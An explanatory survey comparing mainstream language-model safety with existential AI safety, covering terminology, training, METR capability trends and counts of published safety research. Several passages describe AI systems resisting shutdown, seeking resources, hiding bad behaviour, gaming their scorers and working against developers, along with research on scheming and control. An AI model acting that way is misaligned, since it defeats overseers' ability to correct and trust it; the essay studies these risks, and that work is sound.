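# Mainstream Language-Model Safety and Existential AI Safety: Where the Two Research Agendas Overlap and Diverge

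## What the two research agendas are and how they separated

Mainstream language-model safety and existential AI safety are two fields of research into preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Mainstream language-model safety deals with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as companies release them. Its researchers want these models to be reliable and harmless, and to resist misuse by people who try to cause harm with them. Existential AI safety aims to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparably grave and permanent loss. The two fields share methods and employers, and many people work in both. Researchers disagree about which problems matter most and whether progress on today's chatbots will carry over to far more capable systems.

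### Three communities

A common problem in mainstream LLM safety is a user who asks for working computer virus code and says it is research for a novel. The developer wants the model to refuse this request but still help actual novelists. People can work on this problem without having an opinion about human extinction, and many of them aren't worried about it.

One fear in existential safety is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes a result by Nate Soares and colleagues about a system that picks whichever action scores highest on a numerical scale of value. Its designers have to put a value on being switched off. If that value is too low, the system does best by keeping people away from the switch, and if it is too high, by getting people to press it. Even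 a value that leaves the system indifferent to shutdown causes problems, because the system then gains by taking large risks and forcing a shutdown unless the results are very good.

The classic argument for why a machine might resist its designers, which Burden and colleagues trace to Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources. A capable system therefore has a reason to avoid being shut down and to gain resources, even if doing so harms people. Greater intelligence wouldn't fix a bad goal, since a system can be skilled at planning and have nearly any aim. Ben Garfinkel objected that this argument proves less than it seems to. Most ways of arranging an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, yet aeroplanes fly with their windows shut because designers select for that. Burden and colleagues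 welcome the objection but don't think it settles the matter, because designers can only select against bad behaviour that they notice, and systems might become good at hiding it rather suddenly.

A third community, AI ethics, studies the harm AI does to people and groups now, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, and decisions for which no one is accountable. A typical problem is a program that sorts job applications and ranks women below equally qualified men. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), who places himself mostly on the safety side, finds that calls for the other side to be quiet come mostly from ethicists, who fear that talk of extinction diverts attention and money from their work. The little evidence he found suggests the opposite. Attention to AI ethics rose in 2023, after the extinction debate reached the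 newspapers, though he grants that too much else happened that year to be sure of the cause.

Häggström uses "AI safety" to mean mainly work on existential risk. Other writers apply the same term to chatbot refusals, which makes mainstream LLM safety and existential safety look like one field with one set of goals. Journalists have begun to make finer distinctions. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, Katie McQue (2026) describes a range of competing voices where others see two sides.

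"Existential" also has a stricter meaning than in everyday use. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential, whereas a catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, from which humanity might still recover.

### How developers train a language model

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend, and people in more than one of these communities work on it. The usual example is a language model that can carry out an instruction but doesn't. Understanding the example requires some idea of how developers build such a model.

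A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network, much of it from the internet, split into words or pieces of words called tokens. At each point the network gives every possible next token a probability. A training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, it lowers −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. This quantity is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls toward 0. After enough repetitions the network can produce grammatical text, recall a great many facts and do a fair amount of reasoning, but nothing in the procedure favours helpful or honest text over any other kind.

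GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had received little training beyond this. David Krueger (2026) recalls in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that a user who typed "Strawberry -> Fraise", then "Orange -> Orange", then "Apple ->" could expect "Pomme" back. The model could translate into French, but it didn't follow instructions, so users had to write text whose natural continuation was the answer they wanted.

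Developers close that gap with further training on desired behaviour. They may write good answers and train the network to predict them. They may also let the model produce answers, score each one, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. The scores may come from people, from a second model that imitates people's judgements, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers also teach a chatbot to refuse certain requests at this stage. This further training, called fine-tuning, takes far less time than pretraining, so a developer or anyone else with the weights can change a finished model's behaviour fairly cheaply.

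No one writes the model's aims into it. Krueger compares training to teaching a dog tricks with treats. Training results can look good despite either of two problems. In the outer alignment problem, the score is a poor measure of what the developers want, so the model may learn to produce answers that only look right to whoever is scoring them. In the inner alignment problem, the score is fine, but the model behaves well in training for reasons that no longer hold once people use it.

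### How the words changed

The existential worry is much older than chatbots. Burden and colleagues trace it from I. J. Good, through Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Good argued that a machine far better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Yudkowsky and Bostrom reasoned mostly about idealised agents that maximise some goal, and they had no capable systems to experiment on.

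The name "AI safety" came into use around 2015, according to Krueger (2026) in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. He sees the name as an effort to make the existential worry respectable by widening it to include problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and he gives *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, as an example. Other accounts fit the date. Burden and colleagues, for example, write that talent and money arrived shortly after *Superintelligence*. But Krueger's account is the only evidence for the motive, and a paper he co-wrote earlier gives a milder explanation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) says that most work relevant to existential safety is also relevant to smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it through those problems to be concrete. It cites the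 same 2016 paper. Both explanations could be true, because an example like self-driving cars can make the work both more concrete and more respectable.

People also used to sort the work into "short-term" and "long-term" safety. Krueger objects that the short-term label grouped AI ethics with work on crash-proof cars, although hardly anyone worked on both, and that the long-term label implied existential risk was far away. Häggström, writing two years earlier, supports the second objection. He recalls that as late as 2020 the most ambitious forecast put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, and that by 2024 many estimates had shrunk to single-digit years. He proposed abandoning the labels because calling something "long-term" confuses people when many experts think it may happen within the decade. The fact that he still had to propose this suggests the labels faded more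 slowly than Krueger implies.

After "AI safety" came to cover cars and chatbots, people concerned about extinction wanted a term that nobody could stretch, and Krueger says they popularised "existential safety" for that reason. He has a stake in the term, since he and Critch used it in the title of their 2020 report. He gives an example from the British government's AI institute, which he joined at its founding to help direct research. His counterpart there, Yarin Gal, described his own field as AI safety and left out the word "existential".

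The meaning of "alignment" widened in the same way, but faster. Existential-safety researchers had introduced the word for the problem of building a system that people could safely trust with great power, and most of their colleagues in AI thought the problem wasn't real. Then came GPT-3, which could do many things but often didn't do them when asked, and alignment methods made it into a product. Krueger describes a topic that went from "nonsense" to the centre of the field almost overnight. Much of mainstream LLM safety developed from this change. Its researchers adopted the vocabulary and some of the techniques of existential safety, but mostly not the reasons for them. One researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

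Krueger thinks this shift creates a practical problem. When a company describes its model as aligned, it usually means that the model seems to do what people ask. He separates this from the problem of telling whether the model is trustworthy, which he calls the assurance problem and considers unsolved and possibly harder than alignment itself. "Doing what people want" can also mean either following their intent or acting on their values. A translation app only has to do what its user intends, whereas an agent that acts unprompted on someone's behalf would need something close to that person's values. Burden and colleagues define alignment by values, while Krueger says company researchers often mean only intent.

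The latest new label is "AI security". Krueger attributes it to American politics. He says the Trump administration and technology interests tied "AI safety" to "wokeness", and some people renamed their work in response. He is again the only source for that motive. The British institute has also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, though not necessarily for that reason. Meanwhile, "AI safety" often means existential safety again, which is how Häggström uses it.

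### Three claims from 2020

Critch and Krueger wrote the most explicit early statement of how the two fields relate. Their report examines what each of twenty-nine directions in ordinary technical research might contribute to human survival. They focused on extinction rather than other catastrophes because it is a relatively concrete outcome that nearly everyone agrees would be bad. Before discussing the research directions, they made three claims about the AI systems of their day.

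1. Deployments of present-day AI pose no existential risk, because the systems are too limited in what they can do and in where people use them.
2. Present-day AI does pose ordinary safety problems, and solutions to those problems could help existential safety later, provided that they generalise to more powerful systems.
3. Present-day AI also raises problems outside safety, such as fairness, accountability and transparency, and these could become matters of existential safety if AI comes to have much more influence over the world.

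Along with the claim about ordinary safety problems, Critch and Krueger warned that a technique that works on present systems but fails on stronger ones could give "a false sense of security" and so cause existential problems later. This goes further than saying that some safety work is irrelevant to extinction. While a technique that fails openly wastes some of its inventors' time, one that keeps appearing to work can lead a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. For example, people might check a model's answers and reward the correct ones, which works while they can spot the mistakes. Once the answers are too difficult for them, they may reward convincing errors, and the approval scores will look as good as ever. Critch and Krueger didn't say which methods would fail in this way, but they described finding out as an important source of research problems in its own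 right.

The claim about fairness and accountability rests on an analogy. Human institutions can endanger the public if nobody governs them ethically, and the same might hold for AI systems with comparable influence. AI ethics could therefore be part of existential safety, but Critch and Krueger did not estimate how likely the connection is.

### What has changed since 2020

The claim that present systems pose no existential risk was made about the systems of 2020. It rested on the fact that those systems couldn't do much and people didn't use them for much, and neither is true of today's systems.

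The best-known measure of the change comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the *50% time horizon*. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and the researchers fit a curve to the decline:

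p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which that chance is one half. A horizon of ten hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, though the model may need far less time.

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. The horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the chart in November with more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the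 original ones. They found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

The rate of growth is better established than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the timings would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Multiplying the horizon by a given factor also doesn't always require the same improvement in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. All the growth since early 2025 has been above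 that two-to-thirty-minute range, which makes it harder to dismiss.

Models still lag in judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and nobody has a program that can check whether a research idea is good.

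AI developers now use models to build further models. Newsroom America mentions another METR study, heavily redacted and dated November, that says AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Häggström had singled out skill at AI research as especially important because it could feed back into faster development.

None of this proves that present models could cause an irreversible catastrophe. A time horizon measures success at tasks that METR's staff set, and is little evidence of what a model would do with that ability or whether people could stop it. But researchers can no longer assume, as Critch and Krueger reasonably did, that present systems are safe because they are too weak. Their warning about methods that fail later has also become more pressing. In 2020 "later" could mean decades, but if horizons keep doubling every four months, a method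 that researchers test on today's best model will have to work eight months from now on a model that can manage tasks four times as long.

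## What published safety research studies

If safety methods have to keep working on much stronger models, it matters how many researchers are working on that problem. One way to find out is to collect published safety papers and sort them by topic, as several groups have done since 2020. They agree that safety research has grown very fast and that a large part of it is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Their estimates of the field's size differ, mostly because they define "safety" differently.

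### Ten conferences, six years

The most detailed recent count is *Whose Safety?* by Silva and Oduro (2026). They collected the main-track papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025 and kept the 69,290 that had usable abstracts. About three quarters of these come from general machine-learning conferences, a fifth from language-processing conferences, and 2.5 per cent from three conferences on ethics and society. Silva and Oduro argue that racial harm belongs within safety, and they wanted to measure how far safety research leaves it out. Their count is also useful for other questions.

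Language models sorted the papers using only titles and abstracts. A cheap model put each paper into one of four classes. "AI safety" covered attempts to understand, align or protect the most capable systems out of concern about misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. "AI ethics" had its usual meaning. The third class was ordinary reliability work, such as making an image classifier handle poor photographs, and the fourth was everything else. The model's instructions were to keep borderline papers as safety or ethics, and it classified 3,172 papers as safety. Another model then removed those in which safety was a side note rather than a real goal. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

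Safety papers made up 0.5 per cent of the papers the conferences accepted in 2020 (34 papers) and 6.4 per cent in 2025 (1,282 papers). Most of the growth came after 2023, when the share was still only 1.5 per cent. The share of ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout, and safety narrowly overtook it in 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a separate count at three of the same conferences, reports that safety's share rose more than 25-fold from 2019 to 2026, with a similar jump between 2023 and 2024.

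It's reasonable to wonder how far anyone should trust a language model's sorting. Silva and Oduro had a model from a different family repeat the work on samples. The two models agreed on 98 per cent of the keep-or-drop decisions, but on only 85 per cent of the judgements about whether safety was a real goal. Even that 85 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Most papers pass this check, so two careless sorters would often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

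κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when two sorters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For this judgement it was 0.46, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on a little over 70 per cent of papers. One author then reviewed the 34 disputed cases and agreed with the original model's sorting in 29. The growth is far too large for sorting errors to explain, but the figure of 2,182 could easily be off by a few hundred.

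Silva and Oduro also gave each safety paper a main subfield. The table shows the three largest subfields, the four that deal most directly with catastrophe, and two others that come up later.

| Subfield | What the researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study how a network works inside | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find out how it can go wrong | 422 | 19.3% |
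| Alignment training | Train a model towards the behaviour people want | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight | Find ways to supervise work that people can't easily check | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations | Develop the theory of goal-directed agents | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that mislead people or hide their aims | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could, for example, carry out a serious cyberattack | 11 | 0.5% |
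| Control | Limit the damage from a model that may be working against its developers | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | Reduce the risk that AI helps someone cause a biological disaster | 1 | 0.05% |
| All others | | 423 | 19.4% |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72 per cent of the papers. Scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations, control and biorisk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent. This surprised Silva and Oduro, because the field's public case is about catastrophe.

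The counting rules explain some of the low count. Each paper had only one main subfield, so a paper that searches a model's internals for signs of deception could have been counted under interpretability. The count also excluded the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, a likely place for new evaluations. Still, many papers would have to be misclassified or left out for the true count to be several hundred rather than 28.

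The mix of topics has changed too. In 2020 more than half of safety papers tried to understand models, but by 2025 only a third did. Papers on attacking models, defending them, constraining them or testing them for threats rose from 18 to 60 per cent, which Silva and Oduro connect with the spread of chatbots. Agent foundations, the subfield closest to the early existential-safety work on idealised agents, fell from 17.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent, and they write that it "almost disappeared". Its share did, but the number of papers went from six out of 34 to about eight out of 1,282, so the theorists seem to have carried on much as before while many other researchers joined the field.

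### How much depends on the definition

Other counts of safety research give very different totals. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the number of safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000, roughly 2 per cent of all AI research. Silva and Oduro's figures imply 320 from 2020 to 2023. The totals differ partly because the Observatory searched a large collection of scholarly articles rather than ten conferences. The definition of safety also affects the count. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that the Georgetown University researchers behind an earlier count from the same data deliberately chose a broad definition that went beyond existential risk. The Observatory also warns that its model sometimes includes irrelevant papers.

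*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, calls the term "AI safety" "a fuzzy catch-all", so it counts only work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. That scope is clear, but it would miss most work on control or biorisk.

Sorting the same papers under two definitions shows the effect of a definition more clearly. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a wide definition of safety that included robustness. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of its safety papers in their own collection, where their model had classed only 27.3 per cent as safety, 31.0 per cent as reliability and 32.1 per cent as general machine learning. For ethics papers, the two classifications agreed 81.1 per cent of the time. This suggests that the two teams differed much more over what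 counts as safety research than over what counts as ethics research.

The choice of definition can also predetermine the outcome of an argument. Before the recent counts, the main systematic review was *AI Safety for Everyone* by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025). They searched two scholarly databases for work up to 1 November 2023, added papers by following citations from eleven influential works, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383. They sorted these by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest of their eight groups was "noise and outliers", which includes problems like classifiers that learn from wrongly labelled data. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", held the work on systems that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, along with the few papers that dealt directly with extinction.

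Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is much broader than existential risk and that it continues the engineering tradition of making aircraft and power stations safe. This fairly describes the 383 papers. But they had searched for variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", so they were bound to find many papers on robustness. They also acknowledge that their method misses most preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review), much of what companies publish, and everything on forums such as LessWrong. Those are where one would expect to find people who worry about extinction.

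Interpretability remains prominent when the definition of safety research changes. *AI safety* (2020), an early keyword count, described it as the most important source of growth, and it also comes first in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* However, what the term covers has changed over the years. The 2020 count included methods for explaining any model's decisions, whereas Silva and Oduro put most of those under reliability.

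### Work that conferences miss

Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they haven't been peer reviewed and because many later appear as conference papers. This choice is defensible, but it leaves out a type of publication where existential-safety work tends to appear.

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) assembled 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. Their main source, a large open catalogue of research called OpenAlex, had no papers from Anthropic, so they took those from the company's website. Their data still had no proper entry for OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Paper counts also don't show differences in influence. The company papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the university papers.

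Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, including those on the companies' own websites, which conference counts leave out. They found 80 that could help prevent large-scale misuse or accidents. Of these, 39 per cent were on improving human feedback, 24 per cent on interpretability and 11 per cent on safety evaluations, meaning tests for dangerous capabilities. The comparable figure for safety evaluations in the conference papers Silva and Oduro studied is 0.5 per cent. The categories and dates don't match exactly, but it looks as though a fair amount of this testing is done but not published at conferences.

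The same explanation doesn't work for control. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it, although academics and nonprofits had started working on it. They also found no company papers on the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, and only one on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. These counts stop at July 2024, and the field changes quickly, so they don't reliably describe what the companies do now.

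Some research is never published in any form, and Delaney and colleagues list several reasons. A safety technique may also improve a product, so a company won't want its rivals to have it. A detailed account of a safeguard can help people get around it. Writing papers is also tedious. Publication counts therefore understate how much research companies do, and nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

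Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with topics like misinformation, persuasion or the use of AI in medicine and finance. They blame commercial incentives and existential-risk thinking, which they think teaches researchers to look for danger in the model and ignore the setting where people use it. Their complaint seems at first to contradict that of Silva and Oduro, who found hardly any papers on catastrophe.

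Both complaints can be correct. According to Silva and Oduro, 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated measurements and under 1 per cent draw on systems in actual use. A typical paper tries a new training method on a model and reports benchmark scores, without addressing extinction or the use of models in places such as hospitals. A count of topics can't show why researchers chose them. Strauss and colleagues infer the influence of existential-risk thinking from the history of the field.

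### Whether safety and ethics researchers engage with each other

Two of these teams set out to measure how far apart AI safety and AI ethics are. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. This time they included preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model read the full text of nearly all the papers and scored each one from 1 to 4 on "engagement", meaning how seriously it dealt with the other field's positions, and "integration", meaning how far it brought the two fields' concerns into one framework. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high.

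The two scores give four modes:

- *Radical confrontation* is high engagement with low integration. One example is an ethics paper arguing that fears about loss of control assume abilities that real systems often lack.
- *Disengagement* is low on both.
- *Compartmentalised coexistence* is low engagement with high integration. These papers connect the two sets of concerns but don't get into the other field's arguments.
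- *Critical bridging* is high on both. Such a paper might take a safety method for training models on human preferences and ask whose preferences they ought to be.

Disengagement accounted for 95.4 per cent of the papers. The remaining 163 comprised 72 papers classed as coexistence, 59 as bridging and 32 as confrontation. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Confrontation was rare in both fields but more common in ethics (26 papers) than in safety (six). This fits Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to be quiet come mostly from ethicists.

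The 95.4 per cent figure sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but a paper got that label simply for not discussing those tensions. Someone who has found a faster way to analyse a network's internals has no particular reason to bring up discrimination in hiring. Most specialised papers in any science don't discuss neighbouring fields, and it's hard to say whether 95 per cent is high without a comparable figure for another pair of fields.

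The scores are also shaky. When the authors scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model had a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62 but made the comparison less independent.

The two fields overlap mostly in work on values. About 30 per cent of the bridging papers covered moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged papers. None of the bridging papers covered robustness to attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

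Roytburg and Miller measured who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. In a test, keywords alone let through a large share of papers that didn't belong, so they had a language model check the results, which left 6,442 papers. They then labelled authors by the mix of keywords in their papers and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field.

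With two fields of similar size, authors who picked collaborators at random would still stay within their own field about half the time. Roytburg and Miller also report that 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers had a mixed record, with both safety and ethics terms in their work. But their percentages for safety authors (73.5) and ethics authors (68.2) combine to give exactly 83.1 if every collaborator belongs to one field or the other. The calculation seems to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side, and both methods make the division between the fields look sharper than it is.

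Their other measurements suggest a milder separation. They measured the share of author pairs who were connected in five steps through shared co-authors. For pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, the share was 16.9 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent if the labels were random. But for pairs of two ethics authors it was only 15.0 per cent, so by this measure ethicists are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

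Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths from one field to the other. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of the fragility comes from a few people writing a great many papers.

### From subfields to agendas

Even if exact, these figures would describe the divide between safety and ethics, not the one between mainstream LLM safety and existential safety. An engineer who gets a chatbot to refuse malware requests and a theorist who fears extinction both count as "safety", so Roytburg and Miller would record a paper by the two of them as a collaboration within one field. Some mainstream LLM safety work also counts as ethics. Silva and Oduro, for example, class work on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper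 treats it mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. A company's safety team may work on both bias and jailbreaks, and the counts would divide its work between the two fields.

The breakdown by subfield is more relevant to the question. Control research makes little sense unless one thinks a model might work against its developers, so we can safely place it in existential safety. Most subfields are harder to place. Red-teaming, for example, can both save a company from embarrassment and stop a model from helping someone make a nerve agent.

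How much of the published work counts as existential safety therefore depends on which subfields one includes, and mostly on whether interpretability is one of them. The four subfields that deal most directly with catastrophe make up 1.3 per cent of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Adding scalable oversight, agent foundations and model organisms brings the total to 181 papers, or 8.3 per cent. Adding interpretability brings it to 942, or 43 per cent.

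Abstracts rarely reveal researchers' motives. Silva and Oduro found that 37 per cent of safety papers name no harm, and that only 2 per cent of interpretability papers mention harm to people. Critch and Krueger noted that researchers tend to explain existential-safety work through smaller problems. Someone who fears extinction could therefore write nearly the same abstract as someone who wants to debug a chatbot. Their motives may not matter for preventing extinction, since a method that still works on far more capable systems is useful regardless of why it was developed.

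## How to decide whether a problem bears on existential safety

Neither a researcher's motives nor an abstract reliably shows whether the work helps to prevent extinction, so people have to judge the problem itself. Most of the ways they have proposed come down to five tests:

- *Severity*: could a failure of this kind cause, or contribute to, an irreversible catastrophe?
- *Transfer*: would the finding or method still hold for much more capable systems?
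- *Neglect*: would companies leave this work undone if only commercial incentives drove them?
- *Indirect value*: does the work help by setting standards, building institutions or showing that developers can meet a demand?
- *Differential progress*: does the work improve safety more than it improves capabilities, meaning what a model is able to do?

A problem can pass one test and fail another, so two people who use different tests can disagree about whether a piece of research counts as existential safety even when they agree about what it does.

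### Severity

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrowed their account of severity from safety engineering. They write the risk from a given hazard as:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

The owner of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, the exposure by building far from a town, and the vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. Ability to cope is how well people can recover after an accident. The symbols in the risk equation only show that these factors interact, and aren't meant for numerical calculation. But if people lose control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope may be zero, and dividing by zero makes the risk unlimited.

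This helps distinguish harms people can recover from and harms they can't. It doesn't help compare two existential risks, because it makes both limitless, however unlikely they are. Comparing them requires probabilities, and the ones people offer for extinction are mostly educated guesses.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also explain why ordinary standards of reliability aren't enough. Engineers often count reliability in "nines":

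k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99.99 per cent of the time has four. Most products reach a point where another nine isn't worth the effort. If a shop's chatbot misquotes the returns policy once in a thousand conversations, it has three nines, and the shop can refund those customers. Extinction, however, can't be remedied. If catastrophes happen at a constant average rate, each extra nine makes civilisation last ten times as long on average, so the tenth nine is worth as much effort as the second.

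Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, makes a similar point by counting. He imagines some operation that will happen at least a million times, such as one AI system upgrading another and putting it to use. To be just 55 per cent sure that none of these operations leads to extinction, people would need to be about 99.99994 per cent sure of each:

p^1,000,000 = 0.55, so p ≈ 0.9999994

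That is slightly more than six nines. Four nines would be excellent for most software, but the chance of getting through a million operations safely would be effectively zero.

The figure is an average, though, and the doubt may be spread unevenly. If all million operations use copies of the same model, they may well succeed or fail together. Nearly all the doubt then falls on the first few operations, and being 55 per cent sure of the model is about enough. A developer would then learn more from studying the model than from trying to perfect each operation separately.

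A bigger difficulty with the severity test is how much the phrase "contribute to" covers. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is simplistic to demand that all safety work reduce risk directly, because accidents in complex systems have many causes, including pressure to release a product early and operators who have learned to ignore alarms. Their list of hazards that could lead to existential catastrophe includes "eroded epistemics", in which misinformation and persuasive AI make humanity less rational, and "enfeeblement", in which people hand over so many tasks to machines that they can no longer govern themselves. The list is so broad that almost any fault in a chatbot contributes to something on it. One could ask researchers to explain how a small failure leads to an irreversible one, but Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that insisting on a neat causal chain leaves out many of the real causes.

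### Transfer

Critch and Krueger warn about methods that stop working on stronger systems, but the transfer test also includes whether the problem will still exist in those systems. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety researchers should work on problems that won't go away as models get larger. The title refers to the well-known observation that AI methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually beat methods designed to get the most out of a fixed amount. There is little point in patching a fault by hand in this year's model if next year's model won't have it.

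A problem can persist after its solution has stopped working. Ten years from now, people will probably still try to trick models into helping with crimes, but a filter that looks for suspicious words may be useless.

Nobody can run the transfer test on systems that don't exist yet, and extrapolating from current ones is risky. adamk and colleagues admit that scores on a popular test of truthfulness used to depend less on a model's scale than they do now. Someone who applied the transfer test to the earlier, weaker models might have concluded that scale wouldn't help much.

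Paul Christiano, lead author of a 2017 paper on training AI systems from human preferences, raised a related problem in a comment on Critch's post. Developers can check a property only in conditions they can test, but they want to know whether it will hold elsewhere. Finding that out is basically the aim of research on *out-of-distribution robustness*, the study of how systems behave in situations unlike those they were trained or tested in. Critch rates this area 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety and 4 out of 10 for educational value. As part of its educational value, he includes the question of how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times after a thousand safe trials in a controlled setting, which he calls a robustness question. The low helpfulness rating seems odd, because the transfer test depends on what this research finds.

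### Neglect

One more researcher makes less difference in a crowded field than in an empty one. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore advise people to consider how neglected a problem is, along with how important it is and how much progress they could make on it. Critch scored ten areas of research for neglect, and the table shows seven of them. He calls his scores "entirely subjective". He defines neglect as how far technical progress falls short of what is needed, regardless of how many people are working on the area.

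| Area | What the researchers do | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Make systems cope with unfamiliar situations | 1/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Preference learning | Teach systems what people want | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Agent foundations | Develop the theory of goal-directed agents | 3/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
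| Fairness | Make automated decisions fair | 6/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Computational social choice | Design algorithms for group decisions | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning understandable | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | Make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Robustness and preference learning score lowest mainly because companies need them. An unreliable product doesn't sell, and companies have long wanted to predict what consumers will buy or click on. Critch also thinks progress in these areas does some harm, because it lets companies release powerful systems sooner and leaves governments less time to agree on treaties. He extends this objection to most technical alignment work.

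Critch assumes that companies release a system once it reaches a certain level of reliability, so better research leads to an earlier release but not a more reliable system. Christiano disagreed, because he thinks companies trade reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a company releases a product once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. Without the research, it might release the product with a score of 5 for each. If the research adds 2 points of reliability, the company might release it with 7 for reliability and 3 for speed, and the public gets a safer product.

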